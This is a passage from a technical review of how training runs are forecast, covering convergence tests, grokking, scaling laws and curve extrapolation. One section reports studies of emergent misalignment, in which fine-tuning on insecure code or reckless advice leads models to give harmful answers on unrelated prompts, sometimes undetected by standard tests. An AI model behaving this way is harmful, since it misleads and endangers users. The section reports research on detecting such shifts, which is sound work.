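2. At each later step, take the inner product of the current batch gradient with the previous one, by multiplying the two weight by weight and summing.
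3. Add these inner products to a running total.
4. When the total drops below zero, conclude that the run has reached its steady state, lower the learning rate and start again.

Far from a minimum, successive gradients point the same way and their product is positive. Near the minimum, noise in one gradient pushes the weight off course and the next gradient pulls it back, so the product tends to be negative. On the parabola, the expected product when the weight is at θ is

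λ²(1 − ηλ)θ² − ηλσ²

With η = 0.1 and λ = σ = 1, this is negative whenever the weight is within 0.33 of the minimum. In the steady state the weight is typically 0.23 from the minimum, so the sign changes at about the right distance. Chee and Toulis (2017), in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size*, saw the same agreement in their own example. They found this remarkable because the test doesn't require knowing where the minimum is.

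The test's signal is tiny compared with its noise. Pesme and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that even on quadratic losses the test cuts the learning rate too early. Suppose the run above has settled at η = 0.1 and the rate drops to 0.01. After 50 more steps, 37% of the excess variance remains. The expected total is then +1.25, but its random spread is about 7, so the test has roughly a 43% chance of giving a false alarm at that moment. A longer initial stretch helps only slowly. The excess variance falls to 1% within about 230 steps, but the expected product in the steady state is only −0.005 per step, and a drift that small takes about 40,000 steps to equal the random spread of the total. In general, the settling time grows like 1/η and the time needed to detect it grows like 1/η².

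Shallow directions cause false alarms even without bad luck. For example, in a direction with λ = 0.01, the weight may still be 10 away from the minimum, more than four times its eventual typical distance of 2.2. That direction contributes about +0.009 per step, but one steep direction that has already settled contributes −0.053, which is enough to make the total negative. Pesme and colleagues note that a different diagnostic, which Sho Yaida proposed in 2018, also has a large variance. Later researchers replaced Yaida's simple threshold with a formal significance test.

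### The function: grokking

It matters little that a network's weights keep moving if the function they compute has settled. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some properties of the learned function can converge to a fixed statistical pattern, whatever the starting weights, even when the weights do not converge. But the function does not always settle once a network fits its training data. In grokking, the best-known counterexample, the network starts to answer unseen questions correctly much later.

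Alethea Power and colleagues documented grokking in 2022 on small algorithmic data sets. A typical task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan saw accuracy climb under a flat loss on the same task. With 97 as the divisor there are 9,409 possible questions, and the network is trained on some of them and tested on the rest. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) recounts that the networks memorised the training examples quickly, stayed on a long plateau, and then jumped to near-perfect accuracy on the unseen ones.

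Researchers need thresholds to measure the delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures it from the first pass at which training accuracy reaches 99% to the first at which accuracy on unseen data reaches 98%. Because a network may generalise as soon as it fits the data, the paper also looks for the smallest network that shows a delay from all ten random starts. The delay can be very long. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network translates into sequences of actions. The jump came after about 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and after about 115,000 steps at 0.00001.

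Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, is one explanation for what happens in the meantime. In the two-weight network, it would move the weights along the valley from (5, 0.2) to near (1, 1) while the loss stayed almost flat. In a network that has memorised its data, the same slow shrinking can favour a solution with smaller weights that also happens to generalise. If δ is the strength of the decay and nothing else changes the size of the weights, their squared length shrinks like e^(−2ηδt). With η = 0.001, it falls tenfold in about 1,150 steps when δ = 1 and about 11,500 steps when δ = 0.1.

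The delay can then be calculated as the time until the squared length first drops below a threshold. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) developed this idea for modular addition with AdamW. The squared length did decay almost exponentially during the plateau. With two constants fitted on a single combination of settings, the formula predicted the delays of 26 runs with other settings with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays in repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so there is little room for more accurate predictions. This is the strongest forecast of a hidden change in any of these studies. But the method requires first observing the network grok at one combination of settings, so it can't forecast a capability that nobody has yet seen appear.

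The length of the weights also probably isn't a reliable way to predict the timing of the jump in general. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found high test accuracy in networks whose weights were still large. Those networks all had low spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly variation is spread over independent directions. The remaining time to the jump shrank as the entropy approached a critical value, following a power law with an exponent of 1.65. However, in a fit to 1,428 measurements from just ten random starts, the entropy accounted for only about half of the variation in the remaining time. The rest varied from start to start under identical settings.

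The SCAN experiments tracked the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps on different batches depends on their order. If the batches have gradients g₁ and g₂ and curvature matrices H₁ and H₂, swapping the steps changes the weights by about η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂). The defect rose before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. It looks like a good early warning, but only one run never grokked, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

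The warning is much worse at predicting when the jump will come. From the fastest learning rate to the slowest, the time of the warning rose nearly fourfold, from about step 800 to about step 3,000, while the time of the jump rose nearly seventyfold, from step 1,700 to step 115,000. The fitted formula for the lead time, 0.149 times the 1.18th power of the grokking time, has a high R² of 0.99. But for grokking times beyond about 39,000 steps, it gives a lead time longer than the grokking time itself, which would put the warning before the start of training.

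Theory can show which quantities affect the grokking delay in simplified cases. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* claims upper and lower bounds on the delay when training uses weight decay (a penalty on large weights). *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) solves a model with one useful feature among irrelevant ones, where the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the useful signal, the weight decay and the number of examples per input dimension. Grokking also occurs in this model without weight decay, so a formula based on weight decay can't cover every case. When the network has barely enough capacity to fit its data, the irrelevant features can keep test accuracy low even after the network has almost fully learned the useful one.

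### Behaviour that shifts late in fine-tuning

The clearest recent evidence of hidden change in a language model's behavior concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, examined when the harm appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code for about 40 updates, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. At a series of checkpoints, they tested how far the model had learned to write insecure code. They also had both copies complete 240 unrelated sentence openings, three times each, and used another language model to score the completions from 0 to 10. They measured misalignment as the gap in score between the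 two copies.

In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By the end it was 3.1 points with one random seed and 4.4 with the other. At step 8 the model had already acquired 93% of its eventual tendency to write insecure code in the first run and all of it in the second. Over the remaining four fifths of training, the target skill barely changed, while the model's answers to unrelated prompts became much worse. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint at which misalignment was still undetectable.

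Several things weaken this as evidence about a flat loss. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress on the code task with a test score and don't report the training loss alongside it. They counted a checkpoint as safe if the gap was not statistically significant, so smaller shifts may have begun earlier. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and three more did with one seed.

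The pattern also depends on the data. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and at the last safe checkpoint the loss had completed only 39% of its eventual fall on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that misalignment usually rose steadily as the training loss fell, though in some experiments the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. The loss is therefore often informative about behaviour, but it is least useful when the trained task has little to do with that behaviour.

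Apparent jumps can also come from the experiment itself. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and on safe financial advice. Training on as few as 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after the safe training. They also looked for an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight updates, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one around step 200 of the first round but none in the later rounds, so it would not have worked as a warning sign.

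The loss can also keep falling after a model's choices have stopped changing. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small model's ranking of the right word against its rival stopped changing by the seventh pass through the data, but the loss fell another 8 to 12% by the tenth. That result comes from only ten sentences, but the one-weight classifier behaves the same way.

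### What to monitor besides the loss

A plateau may occur only at the current learning rate, and the easiest way to check is to copy the run and continue the copy at a lower rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that from a steady state in which the gradient isn't zero, some smaller rate will reduce the average loss at the next step. The length of the weight vector and the sharpness are also worth recording, because both can drift steadily while the loss is flat.

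Accuracy on data outside the training set is essential, but during a grokking plateau it would have looked as flat as the loss. Internal measures such as the commutator defect can provide an additional warning if someone has tested them on a similar task.

Behaviour needs its own tests, which have to cover tasks beyond the one the model is learning and more than one kind of failure. Of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found either general misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, only five showed both. The tests should also compare the model with a copy trained on harmless data, because any fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour somewhat.

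Testing with ordinary prompts may not reveal a change either. Schreiber and Goldstein gave hostile instructions, such as to act maliciously, to a Qwen3-235B checkpoint that had looked safe. It gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53% and well above the 21 to 27% of the copy trained on secure code. The change had therefore started before the standard test could detect it. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the early checkpoint was not clearly worse than the secure copy.

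Two kinds of early signal look promising but need calibration. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every checkpoint, found that the model began making things up 18 to 22 checkpoints before it became malicious on medical data. On mathematical data, it also began making things up but did not become malicious. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses weight changes to compute a score that rises with the strength of the harmful training objective. A score calibrated on one fine-tuning method ranked models well under another, with rank correlations above 0.9 in four model families. But training choices such as the learning rate shift the score's scale, so a fixed alarm threshold may not carry over between runs.

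The tests also have to continue as long as training does. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed misalignment by holding certain internal features in place. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with further passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, warns that abilities can appear after a small amount of extra training, so tests on intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about the final model.

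## Can the loss of a pretraining run be forecast before it starts?

Before pretraining a language model, a team does not know the curvatures, kernel or noise level that a calculation from theory would need. It can instead train a series of much smaller models, record each one's final loss, and fit a formula to the results. The formula can predict the large run's final loss well if that run follows the same recipe as the small ones. But it can't be used to predict when the loss will stop falling, because in the formula the loss falls forever.

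### The final loss

The usual formula, or scaling law, has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. To find the five constants, researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of data, then search for the values that bring the predicted final losses closest to the measured ones. They often compare the logarithms of the losses and use the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so that one odd run can't dominate the fit.

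According to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size and data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula above to more than 400 runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

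Besiroglu and colleagues checked this fit in 2024 by reading the data points off a figure in the Chinchilla paper, and found that the published constants didn't match them well. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The correction hardly changes the forecast for Chinchilla itself, raising it by less than 0.04 to about 1.97. For the same model with a hundred times more data, the published constants give 1.82 and the corrected ones 1.91, a gap of over 0.09. The correction has a larger effect on the advice about how to spend a computing budget. For Chinchilla's budget, the published constants put the optimum at more than 90 tokens per weight and the corrected ones at about 18, which is close to the 20 that *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as the common rule of thumb.

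OpenAI published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2023, for GPT-4. It fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began but used no results from it. OpenAI reported that the final loss, measured on the company's own code, closely matched the forecast. It showed the match in a plot but gave no error figure.

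### A power law has no finishing time

Under the scaling law, the data term keeps falling indefinitely as data is added. Each halving multiplies the total data required by 2^(1/β), or about 12 for β = 0.28, whereas on a noiseless parabola each halving of the excess loss takes the same number of further steps. Chinchilla's data term of 0.16 would fall to 0.08 at about 17 trillion tokens and to 0.04 at about 200 trillion.

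The data term falls to a chosen tolerance ε after (B/ε)^(1/β) tokens, which gives an estimate of when further data would stop mattering. This estimate is close to useless as a forecast because it is so sensitive to the fitted constants. For ε = 0.01, the published constants give about 30,000 trillion tokens and the corrected ones about 350 trillion. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, even though the two fits agree to within 2% on Chinchilla's loss.

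When to stop training therefore depends on how a team wants to use its computation. A team that wants the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation stops near 20 tokens per weight. If it expects to use the model heavily afterwards, it may prefer to train a smaller one for longer. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that a model with 62% fewer weights than a compute-optimal one can match its loss if trained on 234 tokens per weight, which takes 67% more training computation. Doubling the training computation from there would shrink the model by only about another 11%.

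### How the schedule bends the curve

The formula gives the loss at the end of a run, after the learning rate has decayed. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that a Chinchilla-style fit therefore doesn't predict the loss under another schedule, or even under the same schedule if the run is stopped early, while the learning rate is still high. They looked for a formula that gives the loss at every step, for any schedule in which the learning rate never rises after warmup.

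The researchers started from the observation that two runs reach similar losses when their learning rates, summed over all steps, are equal. By this measure, 3,000 steps at a rate of 0.00009 advance training as far as 900 steps at 0.0003. The run at the lower rate still ends with a somewhat lower loss, because its weights fluctuate less. When the researchers cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps, this extra reduction in loss grew from zero to about 0.09 and then levelled off.

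Tissue, Wang and Wang had already combined the two effects in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024):

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates so far, and S₂ adds up the effects of the learning rate cuts. A cut of size Δη made n steps ago contributes roughly Δη(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is a constant, typically between 0.99 and 0.999. A cut therefore reaches 95% of its full benefit after 300 to 3,000 steps, whatever the new learning rate.

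Luo and colleagues found that the benefit of a cut arrives more slowly than an exponential allows, so they used a power law for this part too:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−a) − B·Σₖ(ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·[1 − (1 + C·ηₖ^(−c)·Sₖ(t))^(−b)]

The sum runs over every reduction of the learning rate up to step t, and Sₖ(t) is the sum of learning rates since reduction k. The bracket is small just after a reduction and rises slowly towards one.

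For each of three model sizes, the researchers fitted the constants to three runs: one with a constant learning rate, one with a cosine schedule (which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave) and one with a single abrupt cut. They then predicted the loss for runs with other schedules, including warmup–stable–decay, and for constant and cosine runs three times as long. The table gives the average error in the loss, with the worst relative error in brackets.

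| Weights in the model | Annealing law | Multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 (0.47%) | 0.0039 (0.40%) |
| 100 million | 0.0068 (0.94%) | 0.0038 (0.58%) |
| 400 million | 0.0071 (1.00%) | 0.0053 (0.70%) |

These errors are small, but so are the differences between good schedules. Li and colleagues found that an optimised schedule lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with ordinary ones on a model with 400 million weights, which is only twice the multi-power law's average error at that size. The law is still accurate enough to choose schedules. Luo and colleagues used it to search for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and the schedule they found outperformed cosine and carefully tuned versions of warmup–stable–decay when tested. Errors that affect all schedules alike would cancel when schedules are compared.

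The formula also has some theoretical support. Luo and colleagues derived a very similar one for a loss made of many parabolas, assuming that the curvatures and the noise follow power laws. In real runs, how quickly a learning-rate cut lowers the loss depends separately on the new learning rate, but in the derived formula it doesn't. They suspect the difference arises because real runs train at the edge of stability, where changing the learning rate also changes the sharpness.

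### Functional scaling laws

Li and colleagues went further and derived the whole loss curve for a model simple enough to solve. Like the linearised network, the model has fixed features and learns only their weights. The j-th feature has curvature j^(−κ), with κ greater than 1, so later features are harder to learn. The model uses the first M features, and a parameter s describes the difficulty of the task, with smaller s meaning a harder task.

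The error along each feature shrinks exponentially, as in the linearised network, but the total error doesn't, because slower features remain after the faster ones are learned. The exponentials sum to a power law, t^(−s). This is a plausible explanation for the power laws in real training, though the derivation assumes power laws in the curvatures and the target.

The researchers measure time t as the sum of learning rates, which they call intrinsic time. In the harder cases, where s is at most 1 − 1/κ, the expected loss then follows

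L(t) − σ²/2 ≍ M^(−sκ) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)·[e(z) + σ²]·γ(z) dz

with e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s) and K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/κ)). Here σ² is the noise in the training labels, γ(z) is the learning rate at time z divided by the batch size, and the sign ≍ means equal up to constant factors. M^(−sκ) is the error a finite model can never remove, and e(t) is what it has yet to learn. The integral adds up the noise. Each moment of training injects some in proportion to γ, and K determines how much of it is left at time t. Since the formula takes in the entire schedule rather than a single number, Li and colleagues call it a functional scaling law.

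The form of K explains why the benefit of a learning-rate cut arrives so slowly. The share still to come shrinks roughly like (1 + t)^(−(1 − 1/κ)), where t is time in a suitable unit. For κ = 1.5, half the benefit is still to come after 7 units and a quarter after 63. A team that cuts the rate just before the run ends therefore misses most of the benefit.

In this model, unlike in the plain power law, learning ends after an intrinsic time of about M^κ. By then the model has learned what its M features allow, and only the noise still changes. With κ = 1.5, doubling M makes this time 2.8 times as long. A language model has no obvious counterparts of M and κ that a team could measure in advance, so the result doesn't give a finishing time for a real run.

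The formula also shows that the exponent for data depends on the learning-rate schedule. For a hard task with s = 0.5 and a model with as many features as it needs, the excess loss falls like D^(−1/3) under the best constant learning rate, so halving it takes eight times the data. Under warmup–stable–decay, it falls like D^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. A value of β from one family of runs is therefore not determined by the text and the architecture alone.

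To test the idea on language models, Li and colleagues turned it into a formula with seven adjustable constants, nearly the same in form as the multi-power law. They trained Llama-type models with 400 million and 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens under three learning-rate schedules. They fitted the constants only to the 8-1-1 schedule, which divides the learning rate by √10 after 80% of the tokens and again after 90%, then used them to predict the loss curves for the cosine and warmup–stable–decay schedules. In their plots, the predictions follow the measured curves closely at both model sizes. Li and colleagues report no numerical error for these predictions, so this test doesn't show whether the functional law predicts loss more accurately than the multi-power law.

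They also used the law to choose a learning rate schedule for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, with 1 billion weights. The schedule they calculated to be best kept the rate high for a long time, then lowered it to far below a tenth of its peak. A run with this schedule ended at a lower loss than runs with the three standard schedules.

All these forecasts need at least one completed run of the same model on the same data. With small models, that run takes little compute, so the forecasts are a practical way to compare schedules. A team that can train its largest model only once has to estimate the shape of its loss curve from smaller models.

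### Curves that collapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that loss curves from models of different sizes can lie almost exactly on top of each other after a simple rescaling. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a series of models of increasing size, each for the number of tokens that makes best use of its computation.
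2. Fit a scaling law to the final losses and take from it the irreducible loss L₀.
3. Plot each curve against the fraction x of its own run, from 0 to 1.
4. Subtract L₀ from each curve and divide by the run's own final loss above L₀, so that every curve ends at 1.

The scaling law itself explains why the curves coincide. Suppose the learning rate is constant and the loss above L₀ is B/D^β + A/N^α. The computation for a run is proportional to N times D. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation gives βB/D^β = αA/N^α, so at the end of every optimal run the data term is r = α/β times the model term. After a fraction x of the run, the data term is larger by a factor x^(−β), and the rescaled curve is

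ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−β) + 1)/(r + 1)

The result does not depend on N, so it is the same for a model of any size. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the loss above L₀ is 50% higher than its final value a tenth of the way through the run, and 12% higher at the halfway point. If the larger models train for too long or too short a time, the ratio between the terms changes and the curves no longer match.

A decaying learning rate changes the shape of the common curve but makes the match even closer. Qiu and colleagues compared the differences between the rescaled curves of different model sizes with the variation in a single model's loss across random seeds. Under a constant learning rate, the two were about equal. Under schedules that decayed to zero, the differences between sizes were smaller than the variation between seeds for as much as the last half of training. They can be smaller because each curve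 is divided by its own final loss, which cancels the random variation that the run has accumulated by time x. Only the noise that enters between x and the end remains, and a low learning rate keeps that noise small.

To explain how the learning-rate schedule shapes the loss curve, they added a quarter of the learning rate times the total variance of the gradient noise to the noiseless loss. This added term is the parabola's noise floor for small learning rates, summed over all directions. With one fitted constant, 0.21, the approximation closely matched the measured curves across schedules, model sizes and run lengths on one dataset of generated images. But it requires gradient noise measured during the run itself, so it is more useful for explaining a curve than for forecasting one. The transformers in these experiments had only about 10 to 80 million weights.

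Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, tested the collapse on ordinary language models while training their Celerity family, which runs from 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They found that curves of different sizes coincide when three things match. One is the learning-rate schedule and another is the number of tokens per weight. The third is a property of AdamW, whose weights are in effect a running average of past updates. The average reaches back over a fraction τ of the run, where

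τ = batch size in tokens/(ηδD)

and δ is the strength of the weight decay. A small τ gives fast early progress and a higher noise floor. The curves of the Llama 2 models don't coincide, because their tokens per weight and their τ differ from size to size.

At 80 tokens per weight, the models' loss curves collapsed tightly onto a common curve. At 20, small differences appeared early, probably because warmup took up different shares of the runs. At 234, the larger models drifted below the common curve late in training because their loss on training text improved more than expected, though their loss on held-out text matched the projections. So a departure from the common curve doesn't always mean that something has gone wrong with the run, and a forecast of held-out loss can be good even when the forecast of training loss is off.

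In one case the departure did reveal a fault. The smoothed loss of the first 1.8-billion-weight run began to rise visibly only after 90% of training. When the team compared the run with the rescaled curve of the 500-million-weight model, they saw that it had left the curve at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. That ruled out a problem with the data late in the run. They repeated the training with different batch sizes and traced the error to a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss. The fault appeared only when the machines processed the data in pieces of particular sizes. After the team fixed it and restarted from before the departure, the new run stayed close to the rescaled curve.

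Each loss curve has to be divided by its final loss, which is unknown until the run ends. Before the run starts, a team can only take the final loss from a scaling law, so any error in that law shifts the whole forecast curve up or down. Bergsma and colleagues instead extrapolated it from a partly finished run, by aligning the curve between 25% and 50% of training with the smallest model's curve. They also fitted a formula for the shape of the rescaled curve to models with 111 million weights, then used it to predict the curve of a 3.3-billion-weight model that took about a thousand times the computation. Letting the formula's constants vary with τ and the tokens per weight cut the average error by two thirds, but the remaining error was about twice that of fitting each curve separately.

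Whether to subtract L₀ is unresolved. Qiu and colleagues got the best match by subtracting it, as their derivation requires, but Bergsma and colleagues consistently got the best match without subtracting anything.

### Changed data, changed models and long extrapolations

In a scaling law, every token counts as new and equivalent to every other. When a team runs out of text and repeats it, the value of each pass depends on how much text there is. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) describes language models trained for 2 to 16 passes over 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, followed by one more pass with a decaying learning rate. The number of passes before repetition reached a chosen saturation point grew logarithmically with the amount of text. A rule derived from a small dataset would therefore underestimate the value of repeating a large one.

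The final loss also depends on the order of the data, and the best order depends on the learning rate schedule. Many teams now finish pretraining with a stretch of selected text, such as mathematics. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that tested when to introduce it. In one set, a 630-million-weight model that had already seen 200 billion tokens of web text trained on another 21 billion, of which a fixed share was mathematics. When the learning rate decayed throughout this stretch, starting the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, the result reversed. In all 19 comparisons of when to start the decay, it was best to introduce the new data at a high learning rate and lower the rate only in the last 10 to 40% of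 the remaining training. A formula with separate terms for data and schedule can't reproduce the reversal seen with mathematics. The multi-power law doesn't cover this case because it assumes fresh samples from one unchanging source.

The effect of data order is still partly predictable. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, used the optimiser's settings to calculate, before training, which part of a run's data the finished model would retain best. They also compared 50-billion-token runs that each had the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. The text worked best in the position where models trained on ordinary data had retained their data best. When the learning rate dropped sharply at 70% of the run, that position came before the drop.

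Long extrapolation magnifies small errors in the exponents. If β is off by 0.02, the forecast of the data term is off by 10% after a hundredfold increase in data and by 20% after a ten-thousandfold one. Extrapolations can also rest on few measurements. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* fits a power law with three constants to five points for each combination of model size and learning rate, which leaves little room to check the fit. It then extends the curves from 480 billion tokens, where the measurements ended, to about 960 billion.

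The Laguna team used these curves to derive a rule for the best learning rate, then applied it to Kimi K2, another developer's model, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule gave 0.00035, while Kimi K2's developers had used 0.0002. The two projects differed in optimiser, data, decay schedule and the share of the network active for each token, and the Laguna team calls the comparison only suggestive. Nobody has shown that 0.0002 was the best rate for Kimi K2, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the rule's error.

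### From loss to task scores

People mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, which even a good forecast of the loss only partly predicts. A smooth and modest improvement in the loss can look like a sudden new ability. For example, a task might have a 20-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's average loss on those tokens is 0.2, it produces the whole answer with probability e^(−4), or 1.8%. At a loss of 0.1 the probability is 13.5%, and at 0.05 it is 37%.

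A forecast of the average loss also can't show whether a model will learn a skill that has too little effect on that loss. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.0002, about 1/25 of the multi-power law's average error on a 400-million-weight model.

OpenAI's results with GPT-4 are consistent with this. The company also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into groups by difficulty, and forecast each group separately. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, which extrapolating from those models would not have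 predicted.

Average accuracy over several tasks is more predictable than accuracy on a single task. The average accuracy of the Celerity models on seven tests rose smoothly with computation. But *Scaling with Collapse* warns that most developers now add text from the training portions of such tests, or special mathematics and code, late in pretraining. This can raise the scores without a matching change in the general loss, so a relation between loss and score found in one family of models may not hold for another. The same paper cites growing evidence that very long training can make a model harder to fine-tune or compress, even though it lowers the pretraining loss.

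The 2026 experiments on data order show that a forecast must specify which text the loss is measured on. At a constant learning rate, concentrating the mathematics at the end of training lowered the loss on mathematics but raised the loss on web text. To forecast such a model's mathematical ability, it would be better to fit the scaling law to the loss on mathematical text, then check on small models how closely the scores follow that loss.

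## How much does the beginning of a run reveal about the rest?

A scaling law forecasts a run from other runs. Once the run has started, its own curve provides further evidence, which a team with many runs in progress would like to use to stop the poor ones early. The first fifth of a run predicts the rest of a smooth loss curve well, but it predicts rewards in reinforcement learning much less well. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict from it whether a run will fail.

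### Continuing a curve

The simplest method is to fit a formula to the beginning of the run and extend it. But formulas that fit the beginning equally well can predict different endings. Suppose the loss is 4.0 after 5% of a run, 3.5 after 10% and 3.25 after 20%. The power law 3 + 0.05/x, where x is the fraction of the run completed, passes through all three points and ends at 3.05. An exponential curve also passes through all three but levels off at 3.21.

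In 2015 Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter dealt with this by combining several families of curves. Bayes' rule gives each curve a weight proportional to its prior plausibility times the probability of the observed points under that curve. In the example, the power law passes through 3.333 at 15% of the run and the exponential through 3.317. If the measured loss there is 3.333 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the observation is about 3.8 times as probable under the power law as under the exponential. If both curves start with equal weights, the power law's weight rises to 79% and the combined forecast is 3.08. The full method also spreads weight over different constants within each family, so it gives a probability distribution for the final value. A team can use this to stop a run that is unlikely to beat the best one so far.

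That calculation must consider many candidate curves for every new prefix. A prior-data fitted network does most of this work in advance, during training. Its developers simulate a large number of curves, hide the later part of each, and train a neural network to give the hidden values a high probability. The network does best on this task when it matches the Bayesian answer, so once trained, it can approximate that answer for a real prefix, including the uncertainty, in a single forward pass. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) introduced such a network for learning curves, called LC-PFN, and compared versions trained on 1 million and 10 million examples. LC-PFN's forecasts depend on the curves its developers chose to simulate, which level off over at most 100 passes through the data.

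A curve fitted only to the loss can badly mispredict the rest of a run during warmup, when the learning rate is still rising. On the parabola with a curvature of 0.005, suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps and the learning rate climbs steadily from zero to 0.01 over the first 2,000 steps, then stays there. After 1,000 steps the loss has fallen by only 2.5%. If it kept falling at that average rate, it would be down 22% at the end, and a formula that flattens with time would predict an even smaller fall. The loss actually falls by 59%. The early loss curve is flat because the steps are still tiny, and anyone who knows the schedule can calculate this effect.

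### A test on 682 real runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built the TEA LEAVES benchmark in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* to test how well different forecasters predict the rest of a real run from its beginning. It has 150 runs each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly from large open projects, and 232 runs that individuals and institutions uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and gives a median and an 80% interval for its value at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the run. Language models also receive the run's settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code.

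The researchers measured skill against a baseline that repeats the last observed value for the rest of the run. They divided each forecast's average error by the baseline's error, took the geometric mean of these ratios over the runs, and subtracted it from 1. Suppose the baseline is off by 0.4 on one run and by 0.1 on another, and a forecaster is off by 0.1 on both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, their geometric mean is 0.5, and the skill is 0.5. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below zero. The published scores also weight each combination of training stage and source equally, so that one large project can't dominate.

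Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, forecast one of the pretraining runs well. In that run, a tiny one-layer model's loss fell from 11.21 to 6.79 in the first fifth of 1,058 steps. Claude forecast a final loss of 4.98, with an 80% interval from 4.48 to 5.50, and the actual final loss was 5.14. Claude's average error over the eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last observed value. When Claude was given only the loss curve, its error on the same run was 0.58.

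Zhao and colleagues tested 11 language models in their main comparison. The table gives the skill of two of the strongest, along with that of LC-PFN and a retrained version of NCPL, a predictor that learns from past runs.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Hugging Face Hub runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
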